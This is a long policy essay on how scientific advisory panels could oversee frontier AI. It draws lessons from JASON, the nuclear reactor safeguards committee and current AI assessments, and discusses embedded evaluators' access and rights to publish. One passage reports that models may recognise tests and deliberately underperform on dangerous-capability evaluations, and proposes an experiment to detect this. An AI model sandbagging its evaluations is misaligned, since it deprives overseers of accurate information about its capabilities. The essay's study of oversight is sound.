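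Companies guard their training plans most closely because the plans show what they expect to build next and how. METR came close to this kind of information while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier rate, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This rough estimate would help a government judge how much time it has to write rules, and nobody could have made it from public documents.

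All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information, and the EU's scientific panel can ask it to do so. In the United States, Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks, but only from 2028. Such laws are better at producing documents than frank conversation. A written request can obtain a test report but is unlikely to reveal that the engineer who ran the test doesn't believe the result.

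Developers don't have some of the information a panel needs. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the organisations using AI hold much of the evidence about how it behaves in practice, such as logs and complaints, and that often nobody collects it. A panel interested in ordinary harms would have to approach hospitals and banks as well as developers such as OpenAI.

### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

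In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Within a week, evaluators responded with a public letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted full editorial control and freedom to disclose the terms of their access, and they said an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines.

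Anthropic has partly carried out its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

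Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, does not meet the letter's conditions well. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

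OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI's terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and broad use of internal systems | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
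| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only with the company's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

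Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

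Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. OpenAI has chosen credible evaluators though no law required it to, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. But employee-like access was the main part of the pledge, and one of the evaluators has said that it didn't get that access.

An advisory panel might not need its own staff inside these companies. Under Transluce's agreement, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. A panel with suitable confidentiality rules could ask to receive them too. The company would be disclosing information that outsiders had already seen, and the panel could compare reports from several developers, which a committee of OpenAI's board cannot do.

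### Who decides what to publish

The simplest rule is a veto, under which nothing is published without the sponsor's or the company's approval. Early outside evaluations of frontier models came close to this. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. Some evaluations still require company approval. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A veto gives the company the most reason to speak freely to its evaluators, but the public can't tell whether a report is favourable because the model is safe.

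With a fixed delay, the panel sends its report to the company and publishes on a set date, whether or not the company agrees. The delay gives the company time to repair security flaws that attackers could exploit once the report describes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The length of the delay is hard to choose. Under a 60-day rule, JASON's plutonium summary would have come out on 24 May instead of in August. Sixty days would seldom make a report on plutonium outdated, but a report on an AI model that is six months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

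A panel can also publish a summary of its conclusions and give the client the full evidence in a secret annex. JASON's plutonium study took this form, but the arrangement failed because the NNSA controlled both the summary and the full report. The arrangement protects the public only if the panel writes the summary and can release it without asking permission. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for AI evaluations. The company and an oversight body would receive everything, bodies that settle disputes would receive the parts they need, and the public would get a standard statement of the result and its limits.

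Finally, the company can limit its review of the report to trade secrets and leave the conclusions alone. The November reports on Anthropic are an example. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators published their main conclusions freely and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They also included a table showing which important evidence they could and could not discuss.

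In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR was free to publish this disagreement, and an investor or a regulator could act on it. But other scientists couldn't properly check METR's judgment without the missing evidence, which METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret.

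Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He may well be right, but a company that can remove anything that would help a rival go faster can remove nearly everything from a study of what makes AI research go faster. McCandlish also described this study as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will redact from their reports.

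A trade-secret review therefore needs someone outside the company to settle disputes. Under Transluce's agreement, a disagreement over redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's safety committee. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is still part of the organisation that wants the redaction. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over access. A panel could use the same arbitrator for redactions, with a short deadline to limit delays.

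### Whether companies would share less

The usual objection to free publication is that companies will show less to people who may write about it. The experience of METR and Redwood gives this some support. They stood by their Hugging Face findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report were affected by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, a panel that needs to be invited back may soften its report before the company asks it to.

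Anthropic's terms suggest that companies do not always share less with evaluators who are free to publish. Reuters reported that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had the deepest access of any of its evaluators and the right to publish without approval. Anthropic's newest partners have the least access and the least freedom to publish. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic trusted METR, having already worked with it on several reviews and seen how it handled sensitive material. In March, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions in the public version. Public anger over the summer's incidents must also have helped, but that anger may not last.

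OpenAI's rule about interviews addresses the objection more carefully. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects the company from unverified claims and gives the public a hint when something is missing. It probably does less to protect an employee who wants to report a problem that management denies, especially if the company chose who would attend the interview.

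Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An evaluator could accept the second restriction, but it would do more harm to an advisory panel, which a government would consult partly to learn how the developers compare. The panel could assign separate members to each company and let them share their conclusions but not the technical details. It would still be unable to make some comparisons, such as checking whether two companies' tests measure the same thing.

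### If AI work becomes classified

Governments could also bring frontier AI under their own secrecy rules. Stix and colleagues mention in a footnote that AI companies may merge with future government projects or undergo a soft form of nationalisation, and leave the consequences for others to work out. They also recommend that companies restrict the use of their most advanced internal systems, possibly to people with security clearances, and share critical information about these systems with the relevant agencies. A government could classify some test results well before it took over any company, because a detailed account of how a model can break into power stations, for example, would be useful to an enemy.

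Clearances would then regain much of the value they had for JASON. Cleared members might see more than any evaluator sees now, and a company could not deny them access if the government owned the files. But many academics have no clearance, and few foreign experts could get one from the American government, so the panel would lose people it needs. The UN's scientific panel would probably lose all access to the subject.

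An AI panel's right to publish would be at greater risk than its access to secret information. The plutonium summary contained no classified information, and the NNSA still withheld its findings. The panel's founders could have some members cleared in advance and write a charter that requires the panel itself to release an unclassified summary within a fixed time. The charter would let the government remove classified passages but not withhold the rest as internal advice. An agency that wanted to hide a finding might get around this by classifying the whole summary. If the legislature were also the panel's client, it could still read the summary in closed session, but it could not easily tell the public its contents.

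## Setting the questions and reporting in time

JASON takes about six months to go from question to report. The two main international assessments of AI are annual, and their writers must cover a far broader subject than a JASON team does.

### A JASON study from question to report

A JASON study begins with a question from a government agency. According to Finkbeiner, the group works for five to ten sponsors each summer. Its members have no patience for "standing around admiring the problem", and they want questions that are well defined, specific, answerable and useful.

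The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* shows how narrow the questions can be. The Census Bureau wanted methods for verifying the identity of people who filled in the 2020 census online. The NNSA asked about a planned X-ray source for underground experiments in Nevada.

An agency worried about AI would have to refine its question to meet that standard. "Is this model safe?" is neither specific nor answerable. JASON could probably accept the question of whether a developer's tests would catch a model that deliberately underperforms. The answer would be useful because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that models may recognise when they are being tested and could lower their scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. JASON's members could design an experiment to answer it, in which one team trains a model to hide a known skill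 and another checks whether the developer's tests reveal it.

JASON meets several times a year. In May 2026 the Pentagon issued a notice seeking a contractor to host at least four meetings a year for about 70 scholars, prepare proposals on the sponsors' topics and coordinate the final reports, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The spring meeting is the time to refine the questions for the summer. Members can ask the sponsor which decision depends on the answer, and they may find that the sponsor has asked the wrong question.

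In summer the members spend six weeks together in La Jolla, California. Officials and outside specialists brief them, then the members work on the problem themselves. Finkbeiner writes that their answers must rest on equations and arguments from scientific first principles, and that they occasionally do experiments. Other members, who also have clearances, criticise the draft.

Sponsors usually have to wait until autumn or later for the finished report. The report on the Nevada experiments is dated 7 October 2016, and the Census Bureau's came out in November 2015. The public summary of a 2014 study on the nuclear stockpile did not appear until January 2015.

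JASON's six-week summer session is about 30 working days. The President's Science Advisory Committee met for two days a month, so its members would have needed 15 months to spend as much time together. JASON's arrangement is much better for a problem that needs calculation and argument, but a sponsor who thinks of a question in August may have to wait until the next summer for a full study.

### Whether technical advice can exclude policy

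Finkbeiner writes that JASON "doesn't touch policy". The rule helps its members stay within what they know. It probably also makes sponsors less nervous about inviting them, because an agency can more easily accept a finding that its sensor doesn't work than a physicist's opinion of its strategy.

JASON has sometimes worked close to policy. In 2019 it examined research security and found that a 1985 presidential directive separating fundamental from classified research "remains a cornerstone" of fundamental science. COGR, an association of research universities, quoted the finding in a presentation. Scientists know a good deal about how secrecy affects research, but the value of a presidential directive is a policy question that physics cannot settle.

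Even a technical question can contain a policy choice. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden dangerous skill, and a panel is assessing a test with two settings. The lenient setting catches six of the ten and wrongly flags two of the other 90 models. The strict setting catches nine but wrongly flags 18. The panel can measure these results, but if the client asks whether the test is reliable, the answer depends on whether catching three additional dangerous models is worth delaying another 16 harmless ones.

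In a discussion published by the University of Virginia School of Law, a law professor named Johnston said that because of uncertainty, "scientific decisions are often inseparable from policy decisions." Scientists who disagree about how much evidence is enough may really be disagreeing about which mistake would be worse.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators, argued that advisers and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy as they work. Calling a judgment scientific gives it authority, so both sides care where the boundary falls. The resulting advice can still have value, but if she is right, a panel can't find the boundary by studying the evidence more closely. It would do better to agree on one with its client and write it down.

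The political scientist Roger Pielke draws a more practical distinction. A "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual questions, an "honest broker" sets out a range of possible decisions and the probable consequences of each, and an "issue advocate" argues for one of them. Pielke particularly worries about advocates who pose as arbiters. JASON is mostly an arbiter, which suits a client that knows what it wants and needs a factual answer.

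Most governments have not reached that point with AI, so an honest broker would be more useful to them. A panel could compare releasing a model now, releasing it only to vetted users, and waiting three months for a better test. It could estimate how likely each option is to let a dangerous capability through and how many users would have to wait. It wouldn't have to recommend one. Members who want to go further could put their ethical arguments in signed annexes, as the hydrogen bomb committee did in 1949, so that readers can accept the estimates without accepting the arguments.

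### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* also avoids recommending policies, but it is a much larger project. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The second edition followed in February 2026, and the team has also issued shorter updates between annual editions.

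Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition. The chair has ultimate responsibility and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, including two lead writers and a leader for each chapter. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

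Governments and companies can try to persuade the writers but cannot veto any of the text. Reviewers for the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the writers could hear what the developers thought was wrong. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although American companies build many of the most capable models. The British government is closer to the project than the other governments because its AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat.

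The chair appointed advisers for a planning phase that began in February 2025, a year before publication. Because there was so much to cover, the team narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had included, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This was a sensible way to save time, but choosing which risks to cover is partly a judgment about what matters, even though the report makes no recommendations.

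### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel took the opposite approach and covered nearly everything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
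- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The UN panel's members first met in March and published their report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. A JASON team takes half as long to study a single narrow question. The UN panel could produce such a broad report in that time only because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. It listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy.

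The panel asked its members only for broad consensus. They affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel probably could not have finished in three months if it had required more, but broad consensus can hide disagreements that readers would want to know about.

For example, the panel compared a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among young American workers in AI-exposed jobs with Danish data that show almost no effect. It took the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, and the panel did not specify an age group for the Danish data, so the two studies may have measured different people. Readers cannot tell whether any member raised this objection.

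The General Assembly wanted a report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The panel's co-chairs kept to that and presented the report as a common baseline for governments, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He was entitled to say so, but a panel that stays out of policy can't stop its client from turning its findings into a call for action.

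The involvement of UN staff was another concern. Oweke explains that governments had wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and to stay out of the panel's procedures and the content of its reports. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the preliminary report, answering to the panel on its substance and to the university on administrative matters. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, but the panel did not explain what they did.

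The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. That leaves ten months between the two reports.

### How quickly the advice goes out of date

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them. The UN panel cites a study which found that this length has been doubling every four to seven months for certain software tasks. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table gives this factor for studies of several durations.

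| Time elapsed | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks: a JASON summer session | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Three months: the UN panel's first report | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Six months: a JASON study from spring to autumn | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Ten months: July 2026 to May 2027 | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
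| Two years | 64-fold | 11-fold |

At either rate, little changes during JASON's six-week summer session in La Jolla. Most of the delay comes while the sponsor waits for the session to begin and then for the report. An AI panel could save more time by shortening those waits than by making its members work faster.

Whether a warning arrives in time could depend on which of the two rates holds. Suppose a panel finds that the best model can complete 10-hour tasks, and its client would want new safeguards once a model can complete 40-hour tasks, which is two doublings away. At the faster rate this takes eight months, so the next annual report would come four months too late. At the slower rate it takes 14 months, so the report would come two months before a model reached that length.

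Bengio and colleagues provide a rough check on the rate. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length therefore doubled about every seven months if the earlier figure was nine minutes, or in less than five months if it was five minutes. Both estimates fall within the UN panel's range, but the two sources may draw on some of the same measurements, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

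Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, so the two-year figures in the table are little more than illustrations. An eightfold increase in task length also doesn't make a model eight times as useful or dangerous. Task length is measured on software tasks, and a model that does well on those may still fail at laboratory work or at persuading a hospital to change its procedures.

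Some findings stay current longer than others. The UN panel wrote that developers largely design the tests of their own models and that AI works badly in most of the world's languages, and both findings will probably still be current in May 2027. Test scores can go out of date much faster. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A panel that puts both kinds of finding in one annual volume will publish some of them too late.

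### Short letters and full assessments

A panel can address this by publishing short letters between its full assessments. In each letter, the members might answer one question in three pages, state when they collected the evidence and which models they examined, and explain what new result would change their answer. If the panel met four times a year, like JASON, it could revise its letters on capabilities at each meeting. Task length would grow about 1.7-fold between meetings at the faster rate, which a client can probably tolerate.

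Few people would check each letter, however, so a mistake that months of review might catch in a full assessment could reach a minister within days. Letters therefore suit questions that a few members can settle by measurement, such as whether a new model passes a test that its predecessor failed. They don't suit questions such as how AI is affecting wages, where a month's delay matters little and a careless answer could do real harm.

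The UN panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. According to a United Nations press release, regular assessments and briefs will give policymakers and the public up-to-date evaluations of the science. The panel has so far suggested subjects including the environment, child safety, financial markets and whether governance instruments work. These are worthwhile, but none is a regular update on what the newest models can do. A February paper by the United Nations (2025) proposed that the panel scan for future developments and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The final mandate emphasises synthesising existing research, so any early warning will have to come in a brief.

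### Consensus and dissent

Members who must agree on every sentence tend to include only what none of them objects to. In AI, where experts disagree about how fast the technology is improving, that may leave very little. The rules of the International AI Safety Report offer a way around this by asking writers to seek consensus but also to explain where experts disagree and why, and by allowing the report to note any remaining dissent.

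Voting is another way to finish a report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that its council of states approve the final text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. This would stop a single government from blocking a report. Voting makes less sense for the scientific findings, because a majority of states can't determine whether a measurement is right.

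For questions about the future, a panel could publish its members' individual estimates. Suppose the client asks how likely it is that a model will complete week-long tasks within a year. The panel could report that 30 members put the chance between 50% and 80%, and that five put it below 20% because they expect progress to slow. This would be more informative than a consensus text, in which the panel might just call the outcome "plausible", because the client would learn how much the members disagree and why.

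Tobacco companies spent decades exploiting scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and an AI developer could use one panel member's dissenting footnote in the same way. A panel can reduce this risk by requiring dissenters to sign their objections and give their evidence, and by stating how many members share each objection. A member who works for a developer would then have to defend an objection in public.

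### Who chooses the questions

JASON's sponsors choose most of its work, so they have a use for the answers but can also avoid embarrassing subjects. Having a range of sponsors reduces this problem a little, because a subject that one agency avoids may interest another. Finkbeiner reports that about 40% of JASON's questions come from a changing set of sponsors.

The UN panel has more freedom because it can choose its own briefs, though it has also told member states that it is ready to take on new tasks. Its co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The opening speaker at one of these briefings called it an opportunity "for the panel to hear your views", according to a United Nations transcript. The UN has 193 member states, so the panel may hear more requests than it can meet, which in practice would leave the choice to the panel's members.

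That freedom also creates a problem. The political scientist Keller (2009), in *Science in Environmental Policymaking*, suggests that scientists may face too little scrutiny when they help set the agenda, and then so many constraints later that policymakers lose valuable advice. In AI, similarly, a researcher could persuade a panel to study loss of control instead of fraud. That would influence policy before anyone writes a finding, and few people would ask why the panel chose that subject.

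A panel could spend most of its time on its clients' questions and keep a fixed share for its own. The forty-member panel in the budget above has 1,200 working days a year. A fifth of that, 240 days, would let eight members spend a full six-week session on a subject no client asked about. The panel should publish its reasons for choosing the subject and let the client comment on them, but the client should not have a veto, because it could still use one to avoid embarrassing questions. Publishing a list of the unclassified questions the panel turned down would also help.

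### The danger of an official consensus

Some critics, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, think an official synthesis of AI research would do more harm than good. The institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written after the 2023 summit, claims that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) suffers from groupthink, sidelines sceptics and lets governments fill its writing teams with scientists who share their ideology. The institute expects a similar body for AI to repeat those mistakes.

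The institute opposes much government regulation, and its complaint that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic is a poor guide to climate science. Premature consensus is a more serious worry for AI than for the climate, because the evidence on AI is newer and thinner. Once an official panel endorses a description of a problem, researchers may find it easier to win grants by adopting that description than by questioning it.

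The two international AI reports also overlap in people and sources. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, like Bengio, work on both; they are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several claims, including the account of the evidence dilemma. A minister who sees the same conclusion in both reports might think two groups had reached it independently, when one had partly relied on the other.

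Defenders reply that governments can't cooperate without some shared account of the facts. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, call a shared, science-based picture an important first step toward collective action. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls global technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment to protect people from AI harms. That second claim is too strong, because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

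A better reply is that officials will rely on somebody's summary of the research anyway. If no public panel writes one, they will use one from a developer, a lobby group or whichever adviser they spoke to last, and none of these has to publish its disagreements. A public panel's summary can still be wrong, as the UN panel accepts when it writes that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision."

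Revision by the same members may not be enough, because they would be correcting a consensus they helped form. The panel could pay a few outside experts who disagree with it to criticise each full assessment, and publish their criticism with the panel's reply. At the daily rate in the budget above, five critics working ten days each would cost $60,000.

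## Giving the advice force over private companies

A panel's advice affects a company only if somebody with power over the company uses it. Legislators can bar a regulator from licensing a product until the panel has reviewed it, make public money conditional on following the panel's rules, or require the regulator to answer the panel in writing. The mildest option is to publish the advice and hope that customers, investors, courts or voters will act on it.

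The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards best shows how much legal backing matters, because it reviewed privately owned reactors both before and after Congress gave its advice some force.

### The Fermi reactor

The US government had a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened it to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) explains that the Act left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. The safeguards committee, a group of part-time consultants, gave the commissioners its opinion of each proposal, but they did not have to follow it.

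In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, a type that makes more fuel than it uses and that engineers understood much less well than water-cooled reactors. Two months earlier, part of the core of a small government breeder had melted during an experiment. In that reactor, the chain reaction sped up as the core grew hotter, and nobody had clearly established why.

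The committee heard the company's experts on 3 June, including the physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company. Three days later the chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public, according to *The PRDC Controversy*. The committee had found no evidence that the reactor was unsafe. It wanted a demonstration that the chain reaction would not speed up as the core heated, experiments on whether a melting core could break through the containment, and faster work on the government's next experimental breeder. It doubted that all this could be ready by the company's target start date of 1959 or 1960.

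The members had agreed on the letter unanimously, but they were not equally worried. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, said he was about 95% confident, apparently meaning that the experiments would provide the missing assurance. He said some of his colleagues were as low as 50%. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the project was worth. His main concern was that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always surprise their designers, sometimes with an apparently trivial detail.

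The public learned about the letter because two commissioners were defending a budget request. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the committee's conclusions into the record to argue for more research money, since the subcommittee had cut a $55 million request to $15 million. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because he feared his colleagues meant to ignore the warning.

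When Anderson asked for the letter, the commission offered it to him on condition that he keep it confidential, and he sent it back. The commission refused the governor of Michigan outright. Embarrassment was not its only reason. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, said he had misunderstood the letter himself until he discussed it with committee members. He added that his staff and the committee usually argued over a project until both were satisfied, so a letter written partway through could mislead an outsider. This was probably true, but secrecy also meant that the people living near the reactor had to trust an agency whose chairman had already accepted an invitation to the ceremony.

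The advice had some effect even while it was secret. On 11 July the company amended its application and promised many of the tests the committee had asked for. At the start of August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. (*The PRDC Controversy* dates the vote to 1 August and Walker to 2 August.) Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. The commissioners added the word "conditional" to the permit and left the split vote out of the press release.

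McCullough told his committee afterwards that the commission had not gone against its advice. Formally, he was right, because the company still needed an operating licence and had agreed to do the research first. But the committee had doubted that the research would settle the matter in time, and each month of construction would make it harder for the commission to refuse the licence. The plant eventually ran. In October 1966 it had the kind of surprise Brooks had described, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, without hurting anyone.

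### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson accused the commission of "star chamber" proceedings and had his staff study its licensing. In March 1957 he introduced a bill to write the safeguards committee into law, require it to review every application for a power or test reactor, and make its reports public. The bill also required the commission to hold a hearing on each application. Compulsory review was a change, because in December 1956 the commission had proposed permits for two smaller reactors that the committee had not reviewed.

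The AEC opposed all of Anderson's reforms but accepted them so as not to endanger government insurance for reactors. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, which seemed far too little for a serious accident. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant already under construction unless the government provided more. Anderson attached his reforms to a bill that added $500 million of government cover, and Congress passed it in August 1957.

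Anyone drafting an AI law could copy the tactic. Developers want some laws too, especially a single federal rule to replace many state ones. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would override some state AI laws. Legislators who want a scientific panel to review frontier models would have the best chance of getting one in such a bill.

The 1957 law did not oblige the commission to follow the committee's advice, but a commissioner who disagreed would now have to license a reactor over a public objection. Applicants also had a new reason to answer the committee's questions fully, because they could not get a licence until it had reported. By November 1957 the committee had written letters on several reactors, including Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant. The letters are still on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website in *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*.

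### The order of May 2025

The committee kept this position for almost seventy years. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's licensing work in the 1970s. He accused the NRC of trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost, and he wanted final decisions on new reactors within 18 months. He could not abolish the committee because Congress had created it, so he told the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025).

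The NRC interprets the legal minimum as still including reports on new reactors and on proposed safety standards. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the commissioners may also refer other work to the committee. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) was trying to fill an empty seat, so the committee was still functioning a year after the order.

The committee was also still finding problems in July 2026, when it reviewed five parts of a sweeping revision of the licensing rules. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supported the changes overall but warned that the NRC was altering so much so quickly that the new rules might contradict one another. The committee also noted, in a comment that resembles the worries of 1956, that the draft guidance did not make clear whether designers had to consider an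 accident in which the chain reaction speeds up and the reactor fails to shut down. In some very small reactors, it wrote, such an accident could be significantly worse than a loss of cooling.

Representative Diana Harshbarger wants to go further than the order. Her *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) would have the committee review a licence application only if the NRC specifically asked. The committee could propose a review but not start one itself. Its reports would remain public.

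*Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the office of Rep. Harshbarger, argues that compulsory review made sense in 1957, when the technology was largely untested and the government had little expertise. It says that the NRC has since acquired that expertise, and that reviewing every application now risks delaying the novel designs that most need the committee's attention. This is a reasonable argument for a mature industry, although optional review would let a regulator avoid criticism by not requesting a review. The same argument favours compulsory review for AI, because frontier models are new and the expertise needed to test them is, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, increasingly concentrated in private companies.

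### Rules attached to research grants

Genetic engineering began in laboratories that depended on public grants, so the US government could control it without a licensing law. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was established that October. With the committee's advice, NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that sorted experiments by risk, set precautions for each class and prohibited a few experiments.

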